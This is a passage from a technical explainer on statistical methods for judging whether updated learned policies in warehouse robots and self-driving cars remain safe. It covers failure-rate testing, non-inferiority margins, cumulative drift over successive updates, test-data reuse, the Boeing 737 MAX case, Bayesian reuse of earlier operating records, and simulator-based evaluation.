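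Nobody carried out an examination before release in either case, so neither can show what one would have caught. Both cases also come from the files of a defects office, which contain few of the updates that worked. Tesla's recall provides little evidence about retraining a driving network, since the remedy mainly concerned the driver. Waymo owns its whole fleet and can check and update every car, whereas a company that sells its cars to the public has less control.

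In both cases, NHTSA had no evidence that the remedy worked when the company installed it. The agency had to ask for that evidence afterwards, along with the mileage or number of encounters needed to judge the results. A manufacturer that has tested its repair properly already has most of this information. NHTSA could require it to file the test results on the day it begins installing the update, and mileage or encounter counts every month afterwards, without delaying the repair.

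## How much testing a changed policy needs

Showing directly that a retrained machine rarely causes serious accidents takes so many hours of trouble-free operation that a manufacturer couldn't do it for every update. Comparing the new version with the old one on everyday tasks takes far fewer trials. But the new version can do as well on average and still fail in new ways, and small losses can add up over a series of updates.

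### Proving a low failure rate

Suppose a machine fails in a share p of its trials, and the result of one trial doesn't affect the next. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p and through n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, testers choose n so that this probability is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

To show with 95% confidence that a machine's failure rate is below p, a tester needs about 3/p trials without a failure. This comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the number of trials n, since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For example, a tester needs about 300 lifts without a drop to show that a gripper drops fewer than 1 box in 100. A gripper that dropped 1 in 100 or more would complete such a run at most 5% of the time. A test that allows for one drop needs about 470 lifts. The lifts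 also have to resemble the robot's later work, since 300 lifts of the same cardboard box are poor evidence about bottles.

Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show a lower rate with 95% confidence, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. At the two million miles a week it was covering in late 2025, Waymo's fleet would need more than two and a half years.

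Even cars with half the human death rate would probably fail this test, because they would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. Cars with a tenth of the human rate would have a 74% chance. Testers could accept less confidence, such as the 50% the car industry sometimes uses for components. That would reduce the distance to 64 million miles, but cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would then pass half the time.

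Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take even longer, because testers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper from the engineering organisation SAE, criticises RAND and two companies in the car industry for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. It proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The criticism doesn't apply to the 275 million miles, which was calculated without a normal distribution.

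Less serious events are much easier to test for. American roads had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that a fleet's rate is lower. Waymo's fleet covers that distance in two weeks. The operator of a large fleet can therefore check its injury rate between releases, but not its death rate.

The warehouse robot has the same problem if its learned network has to stop the arm when someone comes near. To show less than one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper limit for performance level d, the manufacturer needs 3 million hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 robots working 16 hours a day would take about 187 days to run that many hours.

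If the manufacturer updates the network every month and each update resets the count, the fleet never reaches 3 million hours on one version. It works 480,000 hours in 30 days, and a clean record over those hours shows only that the rate is below about 6 per million hours. Even after ten years of monthly updates, the manufacturer could make no stronger claim about the version then running. It would need about 6,200 robots to reach 3 million hours within a month, and those hours would still come after release, when people were already relying on the network.

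A conventional safety layer avoids most of this burden, because its failure rate doesn't depend on the policy. The manufacturer may also be able to claim some credit for the record of earlier versions. *Driving to Safety* considers only a car's mileage, and *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list about system safety, objects that developers' many precautions justify some confidence before the first mile. Its author and colleagues calculated how much the driving adds to that confidence. The answer depends heavily on how much confidence the developers could justify at the start, and strong claims remain hard to prove.

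### Comparing the new version with the old one

Many questions about an update concern common events, such as whether the robot recognises a box, and the manufacturer can answer these by comparing the old and new versions. Finding no difference isn't enough to show that the new version is as good as the old, because a small test usually misses a real difference. If it were enough, a manufacturer would have the best chance of passing by testing as little as possible.

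A non-inferiority margin removes the incentive to run a small test, because the new version passes only if the results rule out a loss larger than the margin. A small test leaves too much uncertainty to rule that out, so the new version fails.

The number of trials depends on the margin and on how often the versions disagree. In a paired test, both versions face the same cases. Suppose testers show each version the same n pictures of goods. They score a picture +1 if only the new version gets it right, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average score is the difference in accuracy. If the versions are equally accurate and disagree on a share d of the pictures, the standard error of this average, its typical random variation, is √(d ÷ n). For 95% confidence and an 80% chance that an equally good version passes, the testers need roughly

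n = 6.2 × d ÷ m²

where m is the margin. The 6.2 is (1.645 + 0.842)², and the two numbers come from the normal distribution, the first for the confidence and the second for the chance of passing.

| Margin | Pictures if the versions disagree on 4% | Pictures if they disagree on 9.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 275 | 650 |
| 2 points | 620 | 1,470 |
| 1 point | 2,470 | 5,870 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of pictures. The right-hand column gives the number each version needs if both are 95% accurate and testers show them different pictures. Showing both versions the same pictures saves more than half the work in this example, because two retrained networks usually make many of the same mistakes.

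Suppose the manufacturer tests update A, the retrained object recognition, on 1,000 pictures of goods in the old packaging, with a margin of 2 points.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 928 | 22 |
| **Old version wrong** | 17 | 33 |

The old version recognised 950 of the 1,000 pictures and the new one 945, a loss of 0.5 percentage points. Their results differed on 39 pictures, so the standard error is √39 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.62 points. At 95% confidence, the loss is at most 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.62, or about 1.5 points, so the new version passes. If the same totals had come from two separate sets of 1,000 pictures, the standard error would have been 1.0 points and the limit 2.1, so the new version would have failed.

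The manufacturer also has to show that update A does what it's for. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, accept a new version only if it is no worse than the margin allows on every measure and better on at least one. Under this rule, update A would have to recognise the new packaging more often than version 1 does and stay within the margin on the old packaging.

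The margin should depend on the harm a loss would cause, unlike Fibresolve's. If a robot picks 1,000 items a day, a 2-point loss means about 20 more missed picks, which the warehouse may accept in return for handling the new packaging. If the robot passes people 1,000 times a day and relies on the network to detect them, the same loss means it fails to detect about 20 more people a day. A margin of 0.1 points would reduce that to one a day, which is still far too many, and would require 400 times as many pictures at the same rate of disagreement. A comparison with the old version therefore cannot replace an absolute limit on dangerous failures.

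### Failures hidden by the average

The 22 pictures that only the old version recognised are regressions. The 17 new successes nearly cancel them in the average. The manufacturer might accept the regressions if they show all sorts of goods. But if 20 of them show glass bottles, and the test set contains only 40 bottles, the new version fails at least half of the bottles and still passes the test.

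In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute trained one policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations of many tasks, then trained a separate copy further on each of 16 simulated tasks. On average, these copies did better than policies trained from scratch. But the copy trained further to turn a cup upside down did much worse than the policy it started from, succeeding in only 33.5% of 200 runs. In 89 of those runs, the robot never left its starting position.

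When the researchers changed the lighting, colours and camera positions, this copy no longer froze, but the copy trained to stack plates did worse than a policy trained from scratch. A manufacturer that tested under only one set of conditions would have missed one of the two problems.

Testers can look for regressions by sorting the test cases into groups, such as bottles, bags and boxes, and setting a limit for each. If they check 20 groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing has got worse. A stricter threshold for each group reduces this risk, but then testers need more cases to detect a real loss. Small groups also provide little evidence. If the new version recognises all 30 bottles in a test set, its failure rate on bottles could still be almost 10%, by the same rule of three divided by the number of trials. The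 manufacturer should therefore collect extra cases from the groups where mistakes would be most dangerous, even if those cases are rare in the warehouse.

On a physical robot, an apparent regression may be bad luck. If both versions succeed in 90% of runs from a given starting position, the old one will succeed and the new one will fail in 9% of paired runs. Testers can check for a real regression by running both versions about 20 more times from that position. They should judge by these additional runs alone, because they picked the position for its bad first result.

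### Trials on physical robots

Physical trials are slow, and pairing helps less than it does with pictures. Testers can start both versions from the same position, but the same version may succeed on one run and fail on the next. If every run has a 95% chance of success wherever it starts, a policy and an exact copy of it will get different results in 9.5% of pairs. With a 2-point margin, testers need about 1,470 pairs, or 2,940 runs. At five minutes a run, that's 245 hours, or about three working days for ten robots.

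Barreiros and colleagues did 50 physical runs for each combination of task, policy and conditions, 1,800 in all, and more than 47,000 simulated runs. The tester in a physical run didn't know which policy was in control. This mattered because she decided when to end the run and might have waited longer for a policy she expected to succeed. For each arrangement of objects, the robot ran every policy in random order, so that a change in daylight wouldn't favour one of them. Before each run, the tester laid a picture of the intended scene over the live camera image and moved the objects until the two matched.

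A separate group checked the scoring of about 27% of the trials and disagreed about whether the machine had succeeded in 2.3% of those, which is more than the 2-point margin in the example. Scoring mistakes mostly add noise if they affect both versions equally, but they could determine the result if testers knew which version they were scoring.

The researchers found that their pretrained policies, when trained further on a task, generally did better than policies trained from scratch and needed only a third to a fifth as much data to do equally well. The advantage was clearest under unfamiliar conditions. In simulation, the further-trained policy was measurably better on 3 of 16 tasks under normal conditions, but on 10 of 16 when the researchers changed the scene's appearance. A manufacturer that tests an update only in a tidy laboratory may miss most of the difference between the two versions.

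Even with 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval for one policy's success rate is generally 20 to 30 percentage points wide, and the researchers warn that many robotics papers may be measuring noise. A test of this size could easily miss a drop from 90% to 80%.

After finishing the trials, the researchers also discovered that a coding error had scaled some of the training data wrongly. Repeating the physical trials would have cost too much, so they compared the corrected and original versions in simulation. The two performed similarly under normal conditions, but the corrected version did better under unfamiliar ones. A manufacturer that fixed such a bug before release would also have to choose between repeating its physical trials and relying on simulation.

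The researchers tested only one trained copy of each policy. Training again on the same data would have produced different weights and perhaps a different success rate, which weakens the study's conclusions about the training method. This limitation matters less for approving an update, because a manufacturer can test the exact weights it releases. However, success with one retraining is weak evidence about the next, even if the manufacturer follows the same procedure.

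Testers can save runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but they need a method designed for this. If they apply an ordinary test after every run and stop at the first significant difference, they will find false differences far more than 5% of the time, because each check adds another chance of a false result. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a sequential test that avoids this. Before the first run, testers choose the maximum number of runs and the permitted error rate. A program then calculates which combinations of successes for the two policies justify stopping after one run each, after two, and so on. These stopping rules keep the chance of a false result over the whole test within the permitted rate.

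| Task | Success rates compared | Runs of each before a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up a spill | 28% and 80% | 8 to 13 |
| Folding a towel | 56% and 92% | 19 to 23 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate | 59% and 68% | No decision after 100 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate | 68% and 76% | No decision after 100 |

The ranges reflect different choices of the maximum. The spill comparison and the first carrot comparison tested one policy under two sets of conditions, and the other two compared different policies. For the towel, the researchers had run each policy 50 times, so the method would have saved more than half of those runs. For the carrot, they estimate that a confident decision would take up to 500 runs of each policy if the true success rates matched the observed ones. In their tests, the method needed up to 32% fewer runs than earlier sequential methods.

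For policy updates, this method is best at catching bad versions early. A policy that had forgotten as much as the one in the block-stacking experiment would fail within a few runs, before it had broken many goods. With an update like A, which should leave most behaviour unchanged, the test would usually continue to the maximum number of runs. Snyder and colleagues stress that an undecided test doesn't show that two policies are equally good. Their test is also designed to determine which policy is better, so a manufacturer would have to adapt it to check a non-inferiority margin.

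### Small losses over many updates

Suppose the manufacturer allows a margin of 2 points and compares each version with the one before. Version 1 recognises 95% of goods and the next five recognise 93%, 91%, 89%, 87% and 85%. Each is only 2 points worse than the one before, but the last is 10 points worse than version 1. This worst case is unlikely, because a version that is a full 2 points worse has only a 5% chance of passing each time. Smaller losses are more likely to pass. In the paired test with 620 pictures and 4% disagreement, a version that is 1 point worse passes about a third of the time.

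Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated it for diagnostic software with a margin of 5 points. They suggest that a manufacturer might keep submitting slightly worse versions without meaning harm, for example to make the software simpler or cheaper to run. A robot maker might similarly switch to a smaller network that runs on a cheaper computer.

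In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each version. In another, the versions improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. The table gives the sensitivity of the last approved version under four rules.

| Rule for approving a new version | Versions slowly get worse | Versions improve, then go up and down |
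|---|---|---|
| Never change the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, with a limit on total errors | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, sensitivity and specificity both fell by about 7 points when new versions were compared only with the last approved version. The researchers designed it to cause a decline, so it shows that a decline is possible under this rule but doesn't measure how often manufacturers would cause one.

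A fixed reference version stops the slide, but once the software has improved a lot, a new version can lose most of the improvement and still pass. If the warehouse robot started at 95% and had reached 99%, a 2-point margin against version 1 would let it fall to 93%. Also comparing with the most recent version, as the FDA recommends, prevents a sudden drop, but the robot could still slide from 99% to 93% in several small steps. Comparing with every version approved so far, as in the last row, would keep it at 97% or above, apart from errors in the tests.

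Those errors also accumulate. Suppose the manufacturer releases an update every month and tests each at 95% confidence. If all twelve new versions in a year were just bad enough to deserve rejection, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. To keep the chance for the whole year at 5%, the manufacturer can set an error budget that allows each test about a 0.4% chance of passing such a version. For a 2-point margin and 4% disagreement, cutting each test's error rate to a twelfth in this way only about doubles the number of pictures needed, from 620 to about 1,210.

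A budget that had to last forever would eventually leave almost nothing for new tests. Feng, Emerson and Simon therefore apply the budget to a moving window of 15 rounds of proposals, and a test's share becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. In another version of their rule, a manufacturer gets extra budget by proving that an update is an improvement.

Stricter rules delay good updates as well as bad ones. When every proposed version in the simulation was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% with the moving budget and 77.1% when the software only had to match its last approved version. The researchers conclude that none of their automatic rules can both approve good updates quickly and control errors indefinitely. They suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years and let the automatic rule handle the updates in between.

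The guarantees also assume that conditions stay much the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier methods control the error rate only if the data keep coming from the same distribution. Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated a changing distribution, using new versions that were worse on average but better at certain times. The rule with an error budget approved some of them, and sensitivity ended at 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original version. A warehouse could have this problem if the manufacturer tested an update on summer stock and the new version was worse at recognising Christmas goods. The update would need test cases from the whole year, or another test before the season changes.

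### Reusing the same test data

The simplest way to keep a series of tests valid is to collect new test data for every update. For update A, this means photographing and labelling about a thousand more items, which a warehouse can do cheaply. Records of patients with a rare disease, or of people falling in front of a robot, are much harder to obtain, so developers are tempted to reuse them.

A test set loses value with reuse even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a developer tries 20 small changes to her network that make no real difference. By luck, one of them does slightly better on the 1,000 test pictures, so she keeps it and tries 20 more. After several rounds, her network scores higher on those particular pictures but recognises goods in the warehouse no better than before.

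Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who tries to exploit the test set in this way. She submitted 50 changes to a model that was already as good as possible, so every change made it worse. The tester used the same 100 cases each time, allowed a 10% error rate for each test, and told her only whether the change had passed. In 75% of the simulations, at least one worse version passed. The tests measured the probability that the model ranks a random case with the condition above a random case without it. By the end, the test results showed that this probability had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

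Feng, Pennello and colleagues also give developers only a pass or a fail, but they count all the versions a developer might submit in response to the answers. With 15 tests there are 32,767 possible versions, because each answer could lead to a different next version. Dividing the error budget equally among all of these would make each test so strict that few good updates would pass. The method saves budget in two ways. When a version passes, its share of the budget moves to later tests, since correctly approving a good version uses up none of the permitted errors. The method also accounts for the similarity between successive versions of a model, which makes their test results tend to be right or wrong together.

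In one variant, the developer describes in advance exactly how she would retrain the model if she ignored the test results. The closer her real updates stay to that plan, the more easily good ones pass. This resembles a predetermined change control plan, and four of the six researchers worked at the FDA. In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 tests, this variant approved 5.5 updates on average, compared with two when the tester divided the budget equally. Both methods kept the chance of approving any bad version within 10%. The researchers also tried their methods on intensive-care records, using the same 500 admissions to test 15 updates to a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure. The variant with the advance plan again did best.

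A robot maker's engineers need to see which cases the new version got wrong, so a bare pass or fail is hard to work with. If they learn that it failed on 20 bottles, they can fix the problem, but they will then adjust the network until it recognises those 20 bottles. The maker can keep two test sets, an open one that engineers may study and a sealed one that a separate team uses to decide on release. Once the open set becomes too familiar, the network's results on it look better than they are. A pass then means little, but a failure is still a good reason to hold the update back.

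Physical trials need fresh material too. If testers always use the same boxes, shelves and starting positions, developers can gradually fit the policy to them, just as they can to a set of pictures, even though every run gives a new result. The sealed part of a physical test should include goods and layouts that the developers haven't seen. Testers have to run both the old and new versions on them, because the old version's results from last year came from a different test.

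## What earlier test results still prove after a change

A manufacturer that repeated every test for every update would rarely finish before the next update was due. It can save work by showing that some old results still hold for the new version. With conventional software, engineers work out which results the change could have affected. They usually can't do this for a retrained network, so they rely on statistics, simulation or, for very small networks, mathematical proof.

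### Change impact analysis

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics and software, requires a change impact analysis. Engineers list everything they altered, trace each item to the safety claims that depend on it, and repeat the tests behind those claims. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends writing the retest plan alongside the change and updating the safety case at the end.

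For the warehouse robot, the result depends on how its software is built.

| Test result for version 1 | A: retrained recognition, in its own network | A: retrained recognition, in one network that does everything | B: faster arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises goods | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat if the camera moves with the arm |
| Moves the arm safely around shelves | Repeat where the arm relies on recognition | Repeat | Repeat |
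| Stops within the required distance | Keep | Keep if the brakes and speed cap are separate | Repeat |
| Failure rate of the laser scanner | Keep | Keep | Keep |

The tracing is easy to get wrong because some effects are indirect. Update B doesn't change the recognition software, but it makes the arm move faster, so the camera mounted on the arm takes blurrier pictures.

When the control policy is a single network, the list of changes doesn't show which earlier results still hold, because any weight may affect any action. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, point out that established practice calls for few, clearly documented changes, whereas retraining leaves no documentation that could directly support verification. The analysis can still identify results that don't depend on the network, such as the scanner's failure rate, but everything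 else needs new tests.

Even a safety monitor's test results may not fully hold after the controller changes. Terrosi and colleagues simulated a car with a learned controller and a separate monitor that braked when its laser sensor detected an imminent collision. They recorded each trip until the car crashed, then replayed it and let the monitor brake in the last two seconds. Further training of the controller sometimes made the monitor less effective, and could even make the whole car less safe even though the controller on its own became safer.

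Suppose the old controller causes 100 dangerous situations per million kilometres and the monitor prevents 90 crashes, so 10 happen. The new controller causes only 40 dangerous situations, but they are harder to detect and the monitor prevents 25 crashes, so 15 happen. A manufacturer that applied the monitor's old 10% failure rate to the new controller's 40 situations would have predicted four crashes. This problem doesn't arise if the monitor can handle every dangerous action the policy might take, as in a sound Simplex design, but many monitors can't.

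### The Boeing 737 MAX

Engineers can also fail to trace a change in a machine that doesn't learn. A flight-control function on Boeing's 737 MAX, called MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, according to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*.

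The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) with its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. JATR's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes how Boeing designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed and then modified it to work at low speed as well. The change turned a "relatively benign" system into a "much more aggressive" one. But Boeing didn't consistently update the safety assessment or the hazard analysis, and nobody identified how the change might add to the pilots' workload.

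Boeing had assumed that pilots would immediately counter strong forces on the controls, but the crews in the two accidents did not. Boeing had also removed the description of MCAS from the draft flight manual, so the FAA board that judged training needs was not fully aware of the function. FAA (2022) later listed three safety issues with MCAS: its reliance on a single sensor for the angle of the oncoming air, its repeated commands, and how far it could move the aircraft's trim. Stumo (2020), whose daughter died in the second crash, testified that Boeing strengthened MCAS in 2016 without telling the FAA. The review refers more cautiously to the FAA's "inadequate awareness" of the function.

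The approval rules also let much of the old evidence stand. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967 and certified the MAX in March 2017 as a change to the existing design. Under its Changed Product Rule, Boeing had to reassess only the parts it had changed and the parts those changes affected. The review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, and that the rule works for separate changes but not for their cumulative effects or for interactions between systems. Its members recommended evaluating how every change affects the whole aircraft, including the crew.

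Among policy updates, the case is most relevant to changes like B, where engineers give an existing function more power and the old safety argument rests on assumptions about the weaker version. It is poor evidence about retraining, because Boeing's engineers knew what they had changed and a thorough analysis could have found the affected assumptions, while even a thorough analysis of a retrained network may miss them. Boeing also made the change before certification, so the case doesn't show what happens when a manufacturer updates a machine already in use.

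### Counting an earlier version's safe record

Years of safe operation by version 1 seem to be some evidence about the safety of version 2. According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, IEC 61508 accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. They consider this too strict, because a small change can greatly reduce reliability but rarely does. However, it is difficult to decide how much the old record should count.

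Strigini, Zhao and others, many of them at City, University of London, have developed a method called conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with test results. Few assessors can justify a complete prior, so the conservative method requires only a few beliefs and uses the most pessimistic prior that fits them.

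*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies this to a new version of a self-driving car. The assessor needs two main beliefs: a probability θ that the old version's rate of fatal accidents is no higher than a strict target ε, and a probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. The assessor wants to prove that the new version's rate is at most p, a looser limit than ε. The most pessimistic prior then contains only three possibilities.

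| Possibility | Weight before testing |
|---|---|
| Both versions just meet the strict target ε | θ + φ − 1 |
| Both versions have a rate of p, or barely more | 1 − θ |
| The old version almost never fails, but the new one has a rate of p, or barely more | 1 − φ |

After n_A miles with the old version and n_B with the new one, all without a death, the confidence in the claim is at least

G ÷ (G + H + K)

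where G = (θ + φ − 1)(1 − ε)^(n_A + n_B), H = (1 − θ)(1 − p)^(n_A + n_B) and K = (1 − φ)(1 − p)^(n_B).

Accident-free miles with the old version reduce the chance that both versions are unsafe, because an unsafe old version would probably have had an accident by now. They do not reduce the chance that the old version was excellent and the update made it unsafe. Only miles with the new version reduce that chance.

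Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the old version's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. The old version must then drive 69 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers, instead of the 275 million in RAND's calculation. If the assessor is certain that the update did no harm, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million, and if 80% sure, about 170 million. The 170 million is more than the old version needed because the assessor has no separate belief that the new version's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate.

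The same beliefs would reduce the testing needed for the warehouse fleet, which had to show less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Version 1 would need about 755,000 hours, or 47 days for 1,000 robots, instead of 3 million hours. An update that the assessor was 99% sure had done no harm would need 206,000 hours, or 13 days, which would make monthly updates possible. If the assessor were only 80% sure, the update would need four months. But the assessor would first have to be 90% sure that the network misses a person less than once in 100 million hours. The 2020 paper suggests that simple, separately verified safety channels could justify such a belief about a car, but a network working alone has no such channels to support it.

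Under this method, once the old version's record is long enough, adding to it lowers confidence in the new version, because it makes the combination of an excellent old version and a bad new one look more likely. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, avoid this by starting from the stronger belief that, whatever the old version's true failure rate, the new version is no worse with probability φ. More evidence from the old version then always helps, but before the new version has run, it can't raise the guaranteed confidence above φ. An assessor who is 90% sure that an update did no harm therefore can't reach 95% confidence from the old record alone, even if it covers a billion miles.

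A few new trials make a large difference for common failures. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates the worst-case chance that a new system fails on its next task. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 tasks and 90% sure that the new one is no worse.

| Tasks the new system has completed without failure | Worst-case chance of failure on the next task |
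|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% |

Without any trials, the assessor has to allow for a new system that fails every time, and ten successes practically rule that out. Littlewood and colleagues also warn against the seemingly cautious shortcut of using the old system's range of likely failure rates as the starting point for the new one. Once the new system has passed some tests, this gives results that are too optimistic, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one.

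The most recent work still deals with a simpler problem than a policy update. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) studies an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving, and leaves software updates to future work. In its example, 1,000 traffic scenarios without a failure in winter could replace only about 120 in summer.

### Why a retrained network might be no worse

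How much the earlier test results still prove depends on φ, the probability that the update did no harm. Salako and colleagues give examples of changes that could support a high value. If engineers add an independent safety monitor to an otherwise unchanged system, the new version should fail only in situations where the old one also failed. If they fix a known bug, the new version is probably better, and they can estimate the chance that it is worse from how often similar fixes have done harm. But Littlewood and colleagues knew of no real case in which an assessor had put a number on this probability.

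Retraining is harder to justify than the other two kinds of change because it can cause new failures, as with the robot that lost the ability to hand over a microphone. Good results in paired tests aren't enough to justify retraining, because they provide little evidence about rare, dangerous failures.

A manufacturer could instead use its own past updates as evidence. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 100 updates does harm, it would need about 300 harmless updates in a row, by the rule of three (three divided by the failure rate). At one update every 12 days, that would take almost ten years. The manufacturer would also have to show that each of the 300 was harmless, which it can't do for rare accidents.

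The old record also has to be detailed enough to separate different kinds of mistake. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions, two false alarms and two missed hazards. If the log contains only the total, an assessor who tries to be cautious can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. The warehouse robot's log should therefore distinguish unnecessary stops from cases where the network failed to detect a person.

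A manufacturer therefore has good grounds for a high φ when it adds a monitor or lowers a speed limit, but weak grounds when it retrains the network that detects people. After retraining, it should use the calculation mainly to find out how confident it would have to be. A required φ of 99% is a sign that it needs more evidence about the new version.

### Whether simulated trials count

Simulation is the cheapest source of such evidence, and many robotics groups now use learned simulators called world models. A world model is a neural network trained largely on video that predicts the next camera image from the current one and the robot's action. The policy then chooses its next action based on the predicted image. A second AI model often classifies the resulting video as a success or a failure.

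Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that their world model ranked policies in the right order but had trouble imitating how objects behave when the robot touches them. Several groups reported closer agreement in 2026. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes a world model that reproduced a public ranking of real robot trials in 100 hours of computing on one type of high-end chip. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports similar agreement for six policies, but its simulator received the first picture and each policy's sequence of actions. The test therefore shows how well the simulator predicts the results of known actions, not how a policy would react to simulated pictures.

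When world models are wrong, they often overestimate the robot's performance. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) and *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) both report higher scores in simulation than in reality. *PlayWorld* (2026) describes "hallucinated" successes, in which the generated video shows the robot completing a task that it would fail in reality. *PrimeSim* (2026) gives the errors in percentage points, but it compares its world model with a conventional simulator, not a real robot.

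In the table, r is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line.

| Study | Reference trials | Trials in the world model | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Persistent Robot World Models* | 5 real for each of 3 policies on 3 tasks | 11 for each | Simulated scores too high |
| *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* | 20 real starting positions for each of 4 tasks | The same 20 | Strong correlation, scores slightly too high |
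| *PlayWorld* | 20 real per policy | 50 per policy | r = 0.877 |
| *RoboWorld* | Public ranking of 8 policies | Simulated versions of the ranking's trials | r = 0.989 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 90 real for each of 6 policies | The same 90 | r = 0.983 |
| *PrimeSim* | 300 in a conventional simulator for each of 8 policies | The same 300 | r = 0.99, average error 2.8 points |

A high correlation is weak evidence that a simulator can be used to evaluate an update. If three policies succeed in 60%, 70% and 80% of real trials and in 80%, 85% and 90% of simulated ones, the correlation is exactly 1 although every simulated score is too high. A rival world model in the *PrimeSim* study had a correlation of 0.91 but underestimated the success rates of the three best policies by 12 to 18 points. Ranking the eight policies in that study was also fairly easy because their success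 rates ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%, whereas update A might change the success rate by a single point. An average error of 2.8 points is larger than the 2-point margin in the earlier example.

A simulator can also be accurate for the old policy but not the new one. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar versions of a policy may misrank one that gets into new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation.

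Testers can deal with this by using real trials to correct the simulated ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) asks how a few real trials and many simulated ones can together give a valid confidence interval. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) sets out a procedure, known as prediction-powered inference. Testers choose many starting set-ups at random, run a random few of them both on the robot and in simulation, and run the rest in simulation only. The estimate is

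average of the simulation-only results + average of (real result − simulated result) in the paired runs

Suppose the new version succeeds in 92% of 10,000 simulated picks. In 100 paired runs, the robot fails seven times when the simulation succeeds and succeeds twice when the simulation fails. The real success rate in these runs is therefore 5 points below the simulated rate, which gives a corrected estimate of 87%. Using a normal approximation, the 95% interval is about 81% to 93%. The 100 real runs alone, with an 87% success rate, would have given about 80% to 94%, so the simulated picks narrowed the interval only slightly. With only three disagreements, all in the same direction, the interval would have been about half as wide as with real runs alone.

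The approximation is rough for so few disagreements. *Beyond Binary Success* uses intervals that are valid for any number of trials and allots about 90% of the permitted error to the correction, the more uncertain part. A bad simulator then widens the interval without making it misleading, as long as the set-ups are a fair sample of the robot's real work. The manufacturer has to repeat the paired runs for each new version, because a correction measured on the old policy may be wrong for the new one.

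### Reusing a mathematical proof

A test covers only the cases that someone ran, whereas neural network verification proves that a network's output stays within a limit for every input in a given range. For instance, it can prove that the network never commands more than 1.5 metres per second when a person is within 2 metres. The software splits the range into smaller ranges until it can prove that the limit holds in each one.

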